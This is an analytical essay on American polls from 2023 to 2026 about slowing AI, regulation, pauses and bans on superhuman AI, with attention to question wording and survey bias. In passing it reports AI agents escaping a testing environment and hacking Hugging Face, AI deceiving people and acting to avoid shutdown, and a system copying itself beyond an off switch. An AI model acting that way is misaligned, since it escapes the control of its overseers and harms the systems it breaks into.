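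In every row, between 1% and 8% want AI to go faster. The polls differ mostly in how many people choose a middle option or say they don't know. Among AIPI's voters, 72% wanted AI slower and 8% wanted it faster, compared with 49% and 2.5% of the Sentience Institute's respondents. Counting only people who picked a side, 90% of AIPI's voters and 95% of the Sentience Institute's respondents wanted AI slower, as did 89% in the AP-NORC poll. The doubts about opt-in panels also make little difference here. The share of all respondents who wanted AI slower was 63% and 64% in the random-sample surveys, and 65% and 71% in YouGov's panel in the same year.

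The rows don't form a trend, because no two of them are known to use the same question. Dissatisfaction with the pace appears to rise by 15 points in three years from the AIMS result to AP-NORC's, but to fall by 8 points from AIPI's result to AP-NORC's.

The two random-sample polls of 2026 help show whether the public panicked. In July, between the two polls, OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Pointer 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). By late September, the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown. This was about the most likely moment yet for the panic that Yudkowsky expected in 2001, but the share who said AI was developing "too quickly" was 64% in the AP-NORC poll, against 63% in Pew's February poll. The polls treated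 unsure people differently, which could mask part of a rise. But among Pew respondents who gave an opinion, 75% said "too quickly", which is higher than AP-NORC's figure. A small group could still have become much more alarmed without changing the total.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in a March 2026 poll of 1,397 adults, 51% thought AI was moving faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast and 8% not as fast. Readers could easily mistake this for a question about whether AI is moving too fast, but people can be surprised by the speed without disliking it.

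### Questions that pollsters repeated

Change over time can be seen only in questions about more general attitudes to AI, which several pollsters have asked more than once. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a yearly survey with Bentley University on whether AI does more harm than good. Quinnipiac repeated in 2026 several questions from April 2025, and Fox News asks voters how worried they are about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania questioned largely the same people twice. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,330 adults surveyed in February and March with 1,320 surveyed in June and July, of whom 1,241 took part both times.

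| Source | Attitude measured | Earlier readings | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021, different wording), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac University | AI will do more harm than good in one's daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
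| Balara, for Fox News | Extremely or very worried about AI | 56% (two years earlier) | 63% (December 2025) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI will have a negative impact on the US over ten years | 42% (February–March 2026) | 39% (June–July 2026) |

Pew's series rises once, in 2023, and then stays flat for three years. Gallup's falls and then returns to where it started. The two trends are compatible because most of Gallup's respondents choose a middle answer, that AI does equal amounts of harm and good (52% in 2026), and people can move into and out of that group without changing how they feel about AI in their own lives. Quinnipiac's 11-point rise in a year came partly from a drop in people with no opinion, from 18% to 11%, while the share who expected more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%.

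Annenberg questioned the same people in winter and again in summer, which lets us check for non-attitudes, or answers made up on the spot. If most respondents had made up their answers, their winter answers would be a poor guide to their summer ones. On the question about AI's impact on the country, the correlation between the two was 0.64 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), so answers were fairly stable over about four months. The figure somewhat overstates that stability, because Annenberg could calculate it for only 1,089 of the 1,241 people, probably leaving out those who had said "not sure" at least once, who are the most likely to lack a settled view. People with steady opinions about AI's impact may also not have steady opinions about its pace.

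The same survey can detect changes in opinion. Opposition to building new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61% between the two rounds, while expectations about AI's impact on the country changed by less than the margin of error.

### Party and age

In a poll AIPI released in 2023, similar shares of Democrats (75%) and Republicans (78%) thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The parties were also fairly close on the pace of AI development in the *Economist*/YouGov poll at the start of June 2026, in which 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents thought AI was advancing too quickly. If each party group contained about 400 people, chance alone could produce a gap of five or six points between two groups.

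In late September, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly, a gap far too large to be due to chance. By then President Trump had publicly pushed back against slowing down, which may have influenced some of his supporters. AP-NORC also asked specifically about AI in the United States. A loyal Republican might hear that as a question about how the country is doing under a Republican president, so the wording might explain some of the gap.

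The majority among Republicans is also uncertain, and the true figure could be just under half. AP-NORC's stated margin of 2.9 points is about 1.37 times what a simple random sample of 2,140 would give. If the sample included 700 Republicans, which is plausible, the same factor gives a margin of about five points for that group.

Democrats are also more worried than Republicans on other questions about AI. In March, Quinnipiac found that 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in October found that 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans considered AI bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. These polls don't show that either party wants AI to speed up, but they suggest that slowing it down, which had unusually even support across parties in 2023,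 may be becoming an ordinary partisan issue.

Age makes less difference, and polls differ on whether younger or older adults are more critical of the pace. In Pew Research Center's February survey, the share who said "too quickly" ranged only from 61% to 65% across age groups. YouGov found that 28% of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18% of older adults. In AP-NORC's poll, younger adults were more critical. Pointer writes that 70% of adults under 30 and 60% of those aged 60 and over think AI "should be slowed", though the question AP-NORC reported was whether AI is developing too quickly.

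### Rising use and cooling opinion

Some of the early pessimism about campaigns for restraint came from the appeal of technology's benefits, such as the jobs and cures that Byrnes expected voters to welcome. If that appeal is strong enough, opposition should shrink as more people use AI and benefit from it.

AI use has grown. The share of adults who had used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026, Gottfried and colleagues reported, though Pew changed how it asked. In Quinnipiac's poll, the share who had used AI tools to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% in under a year, and Fox News found that monthly use rose six points in six months. The exception is Annenberg's pair of surveys, in which the share who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% in the winter to 21% in the summer. In both 2023 and 2026, 52% of adults told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI.

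People who use AI are more favourable towards it than people who don't. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of heavy users, who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, expected it to have a negative impact on the country, against 54% of people who hadn't used it. Part of this gap must be selection, since people who dislike AI avoid it. If using AI also makes people more favourable, which these figures can't show, the effect has been too small to move the national average, or something else has offset it. Opinion might have soured further if fewer people had tried AI.

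Young adults use AI more than older people but are more pessimistic about it, which weakens the simple theory that using AI makes people view it more favorably. In Annenberg's summer survey, only 15% of people under 30 had gone a month without AI, compared with 34% of those aged 65 and over, yet 47% of the younger group expected AI to have a negative impact, compared with 30% of the older group. In Gallup's polls, opinion has shifted fastest among 18- to 29-year-olds. The share who thought AI did more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. This was also the group whose trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell sharply, from 30% to 20% in the last year.

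Ignorance doesn't explain the concern either. In a Quinnipiac poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The people who reported knowing least were the least excited about AI, but also the least concerned. These are people's own estimates of their knowledge, and someone who has read a lot of alarming news may count that as knowing a great deal. Still, the pattern doesn't fit well with the view that worry about AI is mostly technophobia.

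Byrnes was right about cures. Annenberg asked about AI's likely effect in 13 areas, and medical research was the only one where more people expected good than harm, by 57% to 16%. He looks wrong about jobs, at least for this technology, since only 12% expected a positive effect and 58% expected a negative one. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next decade.

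People also tend to rate AI's effect on themselves more favorably than its effect on society. In Pew's February survey, 23% expected AI to be good for them personally over 20 years, but only 16% expected it to be good for society. The October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll found that 57% thought AI was bad for society, while 50% thought it was good for themselves. In Quinnipiac's poll, 70% predicted fewer jobs in general, but only 30% of employed respondents worried about losing their own. YouGov has found the same pattern on many other subjects, with Americans more hopeful about their own lives than about other people's. An office worker can therefore find a chatbot useful every day and still tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast. Personal benefit mostly affects people's answers about their own lives, though the early writers expected it to soften opposition.

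### Wanting less speed without expecting extinction

The majority who want AI slowed includes many people who don't expect the catastrophe that worried the early writers. In a YouGov poll, 65% of respondents thought AI was advancing too quickly. The poll also included an unattributed version of Yudkowsky's claim that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. Of the respondents, 22% agreed with the claim and 50% disagreed. When comparing AI's current thinking and reasoning with that of humans, 43% thought AI was worse and 17% thought it was better.

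By October, one third of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll. More saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems (73%), eliminate many jobs (65%) or leave people unable to make their own decisions without it (62%). AIPI found in 2023 that 76% of voters thought AI "could eventually" threaten humanity's existence. The two findings on extinction are compatible, because a person who puts the chance at one in a thousand can agree that it could eventually happen without calling it a high risk.

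In 2022, Grace reported the opinion that hardly anyone could be convinced of the danger of AI. That might still be roughly right about the danger she had in mind, if "convinced" means sharing Yudkowsky's certainty. But it was wrong if it meant that people would therefore let AI proceed at full speed. The public is also familiar with the idea of losing control of AI. CBS News found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and about 8 in 10 told AP-NORC it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, though few people would tell a pollster that this was unimportant.

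Because people want AI slowed for different reasons, campaigners have a majority much larger than the number of people who accept their central argument. But a truck driver who wants AI slowed because it might take his job could be satisfied by protection for truck drivers, and AI companies could then keep building more capable systems as fast as before.

### Other countries

Polls suggest that the United States is among the countries more worried about AI. Faverio and Kikuchi report that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew has asked. This makes a worldwide halt look harder to agree on, because such a halt depends on the least cautious country able to build the technology. It matters less for a slowdown by one country or a few. Pew's question was about concern and excitement, so people who are less concerned may still want AI slowed.

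China is the case that Americans raise most often, but public opinion there would have less effect than in a democracy. The Communist Party doesn't face competitive national elections, so a Chinese majority for slowing AI could not vote in a government that agreed with it. Americans already take China into account. In a CBS News poll, most said the United States must develop AI faster than China does, while the prevailing wish in the same poll was to slow down. In June 2026, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats told Pew Research Center that it is important for the United States to be the leader in AI.

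## Polls on regulation, a pause and a ban

Someone can want AI to slow down and also want the United States to stay ahead of China, but choosing a policy can force her to put one goal first. The policies that pollsters have asked about since 2023 differ in how much they would slow AI development. General regulation might not slow it at all, and a federal agency would slow it only if it used its powers to do so. Safety tests and limits on training would cause some delay, and a pause would cause more. A ban on superhuman AI would stop companies from building systems that some of them say they intend to build.

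### More regulation

In February and March 2026, 65% of American adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% thought it had done about the right amount and 8% too much, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026). When Annenberg asked again in the summer, the figures were 68%, 22% and 8%. The three-point rise in "too little" is small enough to be chance. Republicans were less critical than Democrats, but 58% of Republicans chose "too little" in the summer.

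The answer "too little" doesn't specify what a respondent wants regulated. Of the 13 areas Annenberg asked about, respondents were most pessimistic about personal privacy, where 69% expected AI to do harm, and children's online safety, where 61% did. Congress could pass strict laws on both without slowing AI development. In the first survey, 43% of those who expected AI's impact on the country to be "very positive" also thought the government had done too little, and few of them probably wanted less AI. Regulation might even help AI spread. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, a Gallup report by Vigers and Lall, links low trust in AI to low use of it, so rules that increased trust could bring in new users.

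Vigers and Lall also reported on a question that asked adults whether the government should put AI rules or speed first. It came from a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness in technology. Of those surveyed, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, 9% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. This is better evidence about speed than Annenberg's question, because people had to accept a delay to get the rules, though accepting a delay is different from wanting one. In the same survey, 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% both held that view and preferred keeping the rules. Gallup didn't ask which rules people wanted to keep,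 and because the question mentioned data security, some people may have chosen the rules for that reason alone.

### A federal agency

In AIPI's July 2023 poll, 56% of voters backed a federal agency, while 82% didn't trust technology executives to regulate themselves, according to The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*. At least 26% of voters therefore distrusted the executives but didn't back the agency. Most of those who didn't back it were unsure (30% of all voters) rather than opposed.

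Other pollsters asked about a stronger agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines. Companies can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, so an agency with the same power over AI could cause long delays. In January 2023, Monmouth University found 55% in favour of such an agency and 41% against. Three months later Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, put a very similar question to 2,444 adults and estimated that 70% were in favour and 21% against. Support may have grown because GPT-4 and a widely reported open letter calling for a pause came out between the two polls. The difference may also come from Rethink Priorities' methods, since it recruited respondents through Prolific, an online pool of survey-takers, and used a statistical model to adjust their answers to the make-up of the population. Two polls aren't enough to separate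 these explanations.

AIPI's poll found about as much support for a new agency as Monmouth's did but only a third of the opposition, mainly because so many of AIPI's voters were unsure. Americans seem more certain that someone should control AI than about who should do it. Annenberg found that 52% favoured the federal government taking the lead over the states, 15% favoured the states and the rest were unsure. In the Gallup survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety, while 48% wanted the government to do it. Some of the 30% who were unsure about AIPI's agency may have wanted strict rules from someone else.

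### Licences, safety tests and limits on training

In the same July 2023 survey, AIPI asked voters about a proposal to require licences for organisations producing advanced AI models, safety evaluations of the models, and audits by independent experts. It had 64% support and 13% opposition. A simpler rule, requiring developers to demonstrate a model's safety before releasing it, had 65% support and 11% opposition. Both had at least eight points more support than the federal agency, although an agency would probably have to enforce them. Voters may find it easier to picture a safety test than a regulator, or they may dislike federal agencies whatever their job.

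Rules about release don't directly limit what a company builds and uses internally. AIPI came closer to asking about development in December 2023, when it polled 1,222 people for *Voters Support Bringing EU-Style AI Regulations to the US*. Three-quarters thought the government should restrict what private companies can do when training AI models, and 64% supported giving the government the capacity to shut down the riskiest AI research in an emergency, with 16% opposed. The training question didn't specify the restrictions, so respondents could have had in mind a ban on training with stolen photographs or a limit on computing power.

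In the same poll, people agreed by two to one that it is the government's role to make sure that companies don't go too fast. This question links regulation to speed more directly than any of the others, and the margin is much narrower than the nine-to-one preference for slower development in AIPI's July poll. The two questions had different wordings and respondents, but the drop is large enough to suggest that many people who want AI slowed would rather the government didn't do it.

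Americans were least sure about the European Union's AI Act, which had already been drafted. After hearing how it treats different uses of AI and requires tests of the most general models, 48% wanted the EU to pass it, 13% didn't, and 39% had no view either way. When AIPI asked whether the United States needed similar regulation that put safety before speed, 64% agreed.

By June 2026, some of these measures were under discussion in Washington, and AIPI asked 1,007 likely voters about them. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) lists the questions and results, and several of the questions included arguments from both sides. AIPI told respondents, for example, that critics thought government testing of advanced models before release could "slow down American AI development". Testing had 59% support and 23% opposition, and 18% weren't sure. Support was higher among Republicans (65%) than Democrats (56%),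 perhaps because the question described the tests as something the federal government was already doing under a Republican president. In a separate question, 65% wanted companies to submit their models for review before release and 22% preferred to let companies choose.

### The six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On 3 April, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed it, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 69%, opposition was 13%, and 18% were unsure.

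Later that month, Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. The polls differed in several ways that could explain the 18-point gap. Rethink Priorities told people that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, without giving a number, and that others disagreed. It also offered a neutral answer, which YouGov did not. The neutral answer explains only part of the gap, because among people who took a side, 84% supported the pause in YouGov's poll and 67% in Rethink Priorities' poll. The rest probably comes from YouGov's one-sided introduction and from differences in who answered. When YouGov tried several wordings in April, support fell to between 58% and 61%.

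YouGov didn't say who would enforce the pause, and the letter had asked companies to stop voluntarily. Rethink Priorities noticed that Democrats were more supportive than Republicans of an FDA-like regulator but no more supportive of a pause, and suggested that people might be imagining a pause that companies imposed on themselves. AIPI's July poll allows a rough check. *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), AI Impacts' review of that year's polls, records that 49% of AIPI's voters supported a "legally enforced pause" on advanced AI research and 25% opposed it. Rethink Priorities got almost the same result without mentioning the law, and AIPI reported that Republicans supported the legally enforced pause by two to one. So legal enforcement doesn't seem to have put many people off, although 49% is just short of a majority.

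A voter who supports a six-month pause may expect work to resume afterward. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked about something stricter, an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, and found 64% support. But respondents could support as many of the survey's proposals as they liked. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the report on the survey by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, shows that regulating AI "like software" was at least as popular as the pause. Since each proposal had at least 64% support, at least 28% of respondents supported both. Someone could want a pause now and ordinary rules later, but I doubt that more than a quarter of Americans had worked out that sequence. Many were probably approving of anything that sounded responsible.

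### A ban on superhuman AI

The same survey has the fullest set of answers on a ban. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, described two kinds of AI, and asked how each should be developed. Expert-level AI would work independently and do as well as skilled people across a wide range of tasks. Superhuman AI would far exceed the best human performance at nearly all mental work. The percentages below come from the firm's report and the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

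| Answer | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17 | 30 |
| Develop it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | 40 | 34 |
| Answers the firm classed as "ambiguous" | 22 | 16 |
| Develop it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17 | 16 |
| Everyone else | 4 | 4 |

For superhuman AI, 64% chose one of the first two answers. The 30% who chose "never" want a ban, while the 34% who want proof of safety first would allow the technology if it were proven safe. That requirement could still amount to a ban, as Grace noted of pauses.

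Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, summarized the poll by saying that "95% of Americans don’t want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have taken this from the 5% who wanted development "as quickly as possible". The other 95% include people who weren't sure and people who would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes, which is roughly how companies are developing it now. The 64% figure is therefore a better summary of the poll.

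Bryson Gillette also tested people's knowledge of what AI can already do. Among the highest scorers, 72% chose one of the two most restrictive answers on superhuman AI, compared with 49% of the lowest scorers. But the quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and take steps to avoid being shut down, and people who read about AI mainly because it worries them would do well on those questions. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that informed people want more restraint.

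Two years earlier, the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey had found that 63% supported a ban on AGI that is smarter than humans, and 64% supported a worldwide ban on data centres large enough to train it. That is close to the 2025 result, even though the Institute asked about an unconditional ban and the 2025 survey let people choose a conditional one. At about the same time, AI Impacts concluded that most people supported a pause on some AI development but didn't support a ban on AI. The two findings are compatible because a ban on AI smarter than humans would leave existing AI alone, which may also be why it drew more support than some versions of the six-month pause.

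In June 2026, AIPI asked people to choose between a broader ban and two other policies. The ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build any AI system more powerful than those in existence, until research proved that such systems would be safe. This is a conditional pause in the terms used here, and it would stop every leading company's next model. The second option, "regulatory guardrails", would require safety and security measures for the most advanced models, including safeguards against bioweapons and against AI evading human control. The third option was no regulation at all.

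AIPI's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 63% of voters preferred the ban to no regulation, while 17% preferred no regulation. But when the choice was between the ban and guardrails, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose guardrails. At least 42% of these voters therefore supported the ban only when the alternative was no regulation. AIPI interprets this as more a refusal to leave AI unregulated than a call for prohibition, which seems right. AIPI also says its central questions present regulation together with the counterargument, but this overstates how balanced the published wording is. None of the three options mentions jobs, China or the drawbacks of delay, and the case for guardrails mentions bioweapons.

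Other answers in the survey sound much more restrictive. For instance, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control of it. Most of those people must also have chosen guardrails over the ban. The two answers can be consistent, because a company could build systems more powerful than today's without building one smarter than people, and the guardrails included a rule about control. Still, a campaigner who cited the 82% as support for stopping the next generation of models would be wrong about most of them.

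Working with other countries on shared safety standards, a much milder step than a worldwide ban, was one of the less popular proposals in AIPI's survey, with 55% in favor and 26% opposed.

### Strict measures and specific ones

The next table lists the main results roughly in order of how much each measure would restrain development. All figures are percentages, and the last column includes people who chose a middle answer.

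| Measure | Source and date | For | Against | Neither, or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More regulation than now | Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 68 | 8 | 24 |
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | Vigers and Lall | 80 | 9 | 11 |
| A federal agency | The Hill, on AIPI's poll of July 2023 | 56 | 14 | 30 |
| An FDA-like agency | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 70 | 21 | 9 |
| Proof of safety before release | AIPI, July 2023 | 65 | 11 | 24 |
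| Licences, evaluations and audits | AIPI, July 2023 | 64 | 13 | 23 |
| Power to shut down risky research | AIPI, December 2023 | 64 | 16 | 20 |
| Six-month pause | YouGov, 3 April 2023 | 69 | 13 | 18 |
| Six-month pause | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 51 | 25 | 24 |
| Legally enforced pause | AI Impacts, on AIPI's poll of July 2023 | 49 | 25 | 26 |
| No superhuman AI until proven safe, or ever | Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | 64 | 16 | 20 |
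| Nothing more powerful than today's AI until proven safe, instead of no regulation | AIPI, June 2026 | 63 | 17 | 19 |
| The same, instead of guardrails | AIPI, June 2026 | 21 | 66 | 13 |

Support doesn't fall steadily down the table, and much of the variation comes from differences in pollster and wording. AIPI's July 2023 poll gives the best comparison because the same voters answered all its questions. They were less sure about specific policies than about the general goal. While 72% wanted AI slowed, support for the individual measures ranged from 49% to 65%, and the share taking neither side rose from 20% to between 23% and 30%.

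Among the policies, though, the more detailed ones didn't do worse. Licences with evaluations and audits were more popular than an unspecified agency, which had the largest share of unsure voters. Opposition rose with strictness, from between 11% and 14% for the agency, the licences and the safety tests to 25% for the legally enforced pause. Supporters of the pause still outnumbered opponents by two to one.

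Yudkowsky feared that a panicked public would support crude restrictions as readily as careful ones. The 2023 AIMS survey results look a little like that. In it, 71% supported regulation that slows AI, 69% a six-month pause and 63% a ban on smarter-than-human AGI, so support fell only slightly for much stricter measures. A global ban on robot-human hybrids, which no one was close to building, had 72% support. But the survey asked about each proposal separately, so people could support all of them. (When it asked about opposition to regulation that slows AI, 37% were opposed, which doesn't fit with 71% in favour.) When AIPI asked voters to choose between guardrails and a ban, they chose guardrails by three to one. Legislators also have to choose between bills, so I would give AIPI's result more weight, and it counts against panic.

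The polling is less reassuring about the laws that might follow. The most popular proposal in AIPI's 2026 survey was a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, which 86% supported and 6% opposed. It resembles the "unbreakable" features that Yudkowsky expected legislators to demand. AIPI didn't tell voters how such a switch would work, and notes that researchers have long treated reliable shutdown as an unsolved problem. Cutting the power to a data centre is easy enough, but a guarantee would also have to cover a system that had copied itself elsewhere.

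## How question wording changes the result

Support for a proposed ban fell from 63% to 21% when AIPI offered guardrails, rather than no regulation, as the alternative. Smaller wording changes also affect results, including on whether AI development should slow down.

In its September 2023 review, AI Impacts concluded that most people preferred slowing AI progress to accelerating it. That could mean that more people want AI slower than faster, or that more than half of all Americans want it slower. Every poll on pace in the review supports the first reading, but only some found a majority.

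### Three polls from 2023

Public First (2023), a British research company, asked 2,052 American adults in March 2023 what to do "given the potential risks and benefits from advanced AI". The largest group, 39%, wanted to continue at around the same pace, while 33% wanted to slow development, 11% wanted to accelerate it and 16% didn't know. The table compares these answers with those from the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey and AIPI's July poll. All figures are percentages.

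| Poll | Slow down, or too fast | Speed up, or too slow | Neither side | Slow share of people who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, March 2023 | 33 | 11 | 55 | 75 |
| Sentience Institute (AIMS), 2023 | 49 | 2.5 | 49 | 95 |
| AIPI, July 2023 | 72 | 8 or 12 | 20 or 16 | 90 or 86 |

AIPI's row has two versions because accounts of its poll conflict. Its press release reported that 8% wanted to speed AI up, and news stories such as Tech Newsday's *Americans worried about AI risks* (2023) repeated the figure. But AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running list of polls and their questions, gives 12% for the answer that "we should more quickly develop and deploy" AI. It gives 8% for another question in the same poll, where 82% chose to "go slowly and deliberately". The press release may have combined the 72% from the first question with the 8% from the second.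 Using 12% instead weakens AIPI's result only slightly.

In all three polls, at least three-quarters of the people who took a side wanted AI development slowed. Among all respondents, the share ranged from a third to nearly three-quarters, so a journalist in 2023 could accurately report either minority or large-majority support, depending on the poll.

The dates explain part of the gap. Public First finished polling on 19 March, days after the release of GPT-4 and before the open letter calling for a pause. Concern about AI was rising in Pew's surveys around then, so Public First would probably have found more support for slowing in July, when AIPI polled. But four months are unlikely to account for all 39 points between the two results.

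Public First's respondents also had little experience of the new chatbots. Dupont, Wride and colleagues (2023) reported in the company's write-up, *What does the public think about AI?*, that around a third of adults had used ChatGPT. But the company's tables show that only the 32% who had heard of ChatGPT answered that question, and a third of them had used it, which is about one adult in ten.

Republicans in this poll were more likely than Democrats to support slowing AI (43% to 29%). AP-NORC found the reverse in September 2026. The questions differ too much to prove that the parties switched positions, but the result is a reason not to treat caution about AI as a naturally Democratic position.

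### Middle answers

The best way to measure the effect of a question's wording is a split-ballot experiment. The pollster randomly assigns each half of a sample a different version of the question and attributes any gap larger than chance would explain to the wording. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran many of these experiments in the 1970s and collected them in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). When they offered people an explicit middle answer, the share choosing it typically rose by 10 to 20 points. The balance between the two sides hardly changed, because the middle answer drew from both in proportion to their size.

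Public First and the Sentience Institute both offered a middle answer. Published accounts of AIPI's question list only two sides, with the remaining voters unsure or unwilling to choose. If AIPI had added "about the same pace" and a quarter of its voters had moved there, drawn proportionally from each of the other answers, its 72% would have fallen to 54%, a much smaller majority.

The three polls must differ in more than the middle answer, because otherwise the last column of the table would show roughly the same figure in each row. The figures run from 75% to 95%, and chance accounts for only about three points either way in Public First's poll. The wording of the faster option probably matters too. In the AIMS survey, people who wanted more speed had to say that AI development was too slow, an unlikely view in the year of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Public First's respondents could say that development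 should accelerate, which might appeal even to someone who thought the current pace was good.

Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* shows how much the result depends on which answers a pollster counts as the middle. In January 2024 Verasight, a survey company that paid for the poll itself, asked 1,000 adults to place themselves on a scale from 1 (speed up) to 7 (slow down). If only 4 counts as the middle, 47% leaned towards slowing, 24% leaned towards speeding up and 29% were in the middle.

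Verasight did not offer "about the same pace" as an answer. If people near the centre of its scale would have picked that option, only the two outermost points at each end should count as support for slowing down or speeding up. Counted that way, 33% wanted to slow down, 14% wanted to speed up and 54% were in the middle, close to Public First's 33%, 11% and 55%. The match is partly luck, since the two companies asked different questions ten months apart. Still, 33% and 47% support for slowing could easily describe the same public, with about one person in seven leaning mildly towards caution and unsure whether that counts as wanting a slowdown.

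By 2026, Pew, YouGov and AP-NORC were all finding that between 63% and 65% of respondents thought AI was moving too fast, even though each poll offered a middle answer such as "about the right pace". These polls asked people to judge the pace, while Public First's 2023 poll asked them to choose a policy, so comparing the results doesn't measure how far opinion moved.

### Agreeing with statements

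Some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster reads out, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence. Schuman and Presser demonstrated it by giving two groups opposite statements about crime. About 60% of one group agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions, and about 57% of the other agreed that social conditions were more to blame than individuals. Some people in each group must have been ready to agree with either statement.

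Agreement with a dramatic statement about a risk is a poor guide to how people would rate that risk against others. According to AI Impacts, the polling company Morning Consult found in 2017 that 50% of Americans agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat, and 31% disagreed. A year later GovAI, a research group on AI governance, asked Americans to assess a list of 15 global risks, and AI came out near the bottom.

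The AIMS survey allows a rough estimate of the size of the effect. It found 71% in favour of government regulation that slows AI, but when it asked about opposition to the same thing, 37% said they were opposed. Let *y* be the share who would say yes to either version, and *n* the share who would say yes to neither. Then genuine supporters are 71 − *y*, genuine opponents are 37 − *y*, and everyone together makes

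(71 − *y*) + (37 − *y*) + *y* + *n* = 100

so *y* = 8 + *n*. At least 8% of respondents would have agreed with whichever version they met. Genuine support was therefore at most 63%, and genuine opposition at most 29%. The 34-point gap between them stays the same whatever *n* is, but if more than 13% would have said yes to neither version, genuine support drops below half. (The sum ignores sampling error, and it assumes that similar people answered both versions.)

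AIPI used several formats on the same voters in July 2023. When asked about the statement that technology executives can't be trusted to regulate themselves, 82% agreed and 13% disagreed. When asked to choose between government regulation and industry self-regulation, after brief arguments, 57% chose government and 18% chose industry. Some of the drop makes sense, because a voter can distrust both executives and officials. AI Literacy Lab (2023), a project at Northeastern University, found that 56% didn't think private companies should set the standards for AI by themselves, which is close to the 57% who chose government regulation in AIPI's poll.

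However, acquiescence doesn't explain AIPI's main result on pace, because that question offered two opposing answers instead of a single statement to agree with. When AIPI asked whether people agreed that it would be a good thing if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", support for slowing was lower, with 62% agreeing and 26% disagreeing. The word "stopped" probably put off some people who wanted only a slowdown, and this outweighed any tendency to agree.

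People can also sincerely agree with two statements that seem to conflict. *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a collection of polls compiled by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, includes a March 2026 Ipsos poll in which 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76% agreed that people need to keep up with AI's advance. At least 42% therefore agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since a bookkeeper might take an evening course on AI tools and still wish that the tools would stop changing every month.

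### "Don't know" and opinions about nothing

In 1980 the political scientist George Bishop and colleagues published a survey that asked people in Cincinnati about the "Public Affairs Act of 1975". No such law existed, but about a third gave an opinion on it. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion. The experiment is the standard demonstration that people give pollsters opinions they don't really hold, and that they do so less often when it is easy to say "don't know".

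Public First's poll seems to include a similar test. It asked how familiar people were with artificial intelligence, cryptocurrency, neural nets and "Panagosha", which appears to be an invented name. Twelve per cent had heard of Panagosha, and 5% felt able to explain what it was. Public First then asked those who had heard of it how they felt about it, and almost half felt positive, while 6% felt negative.

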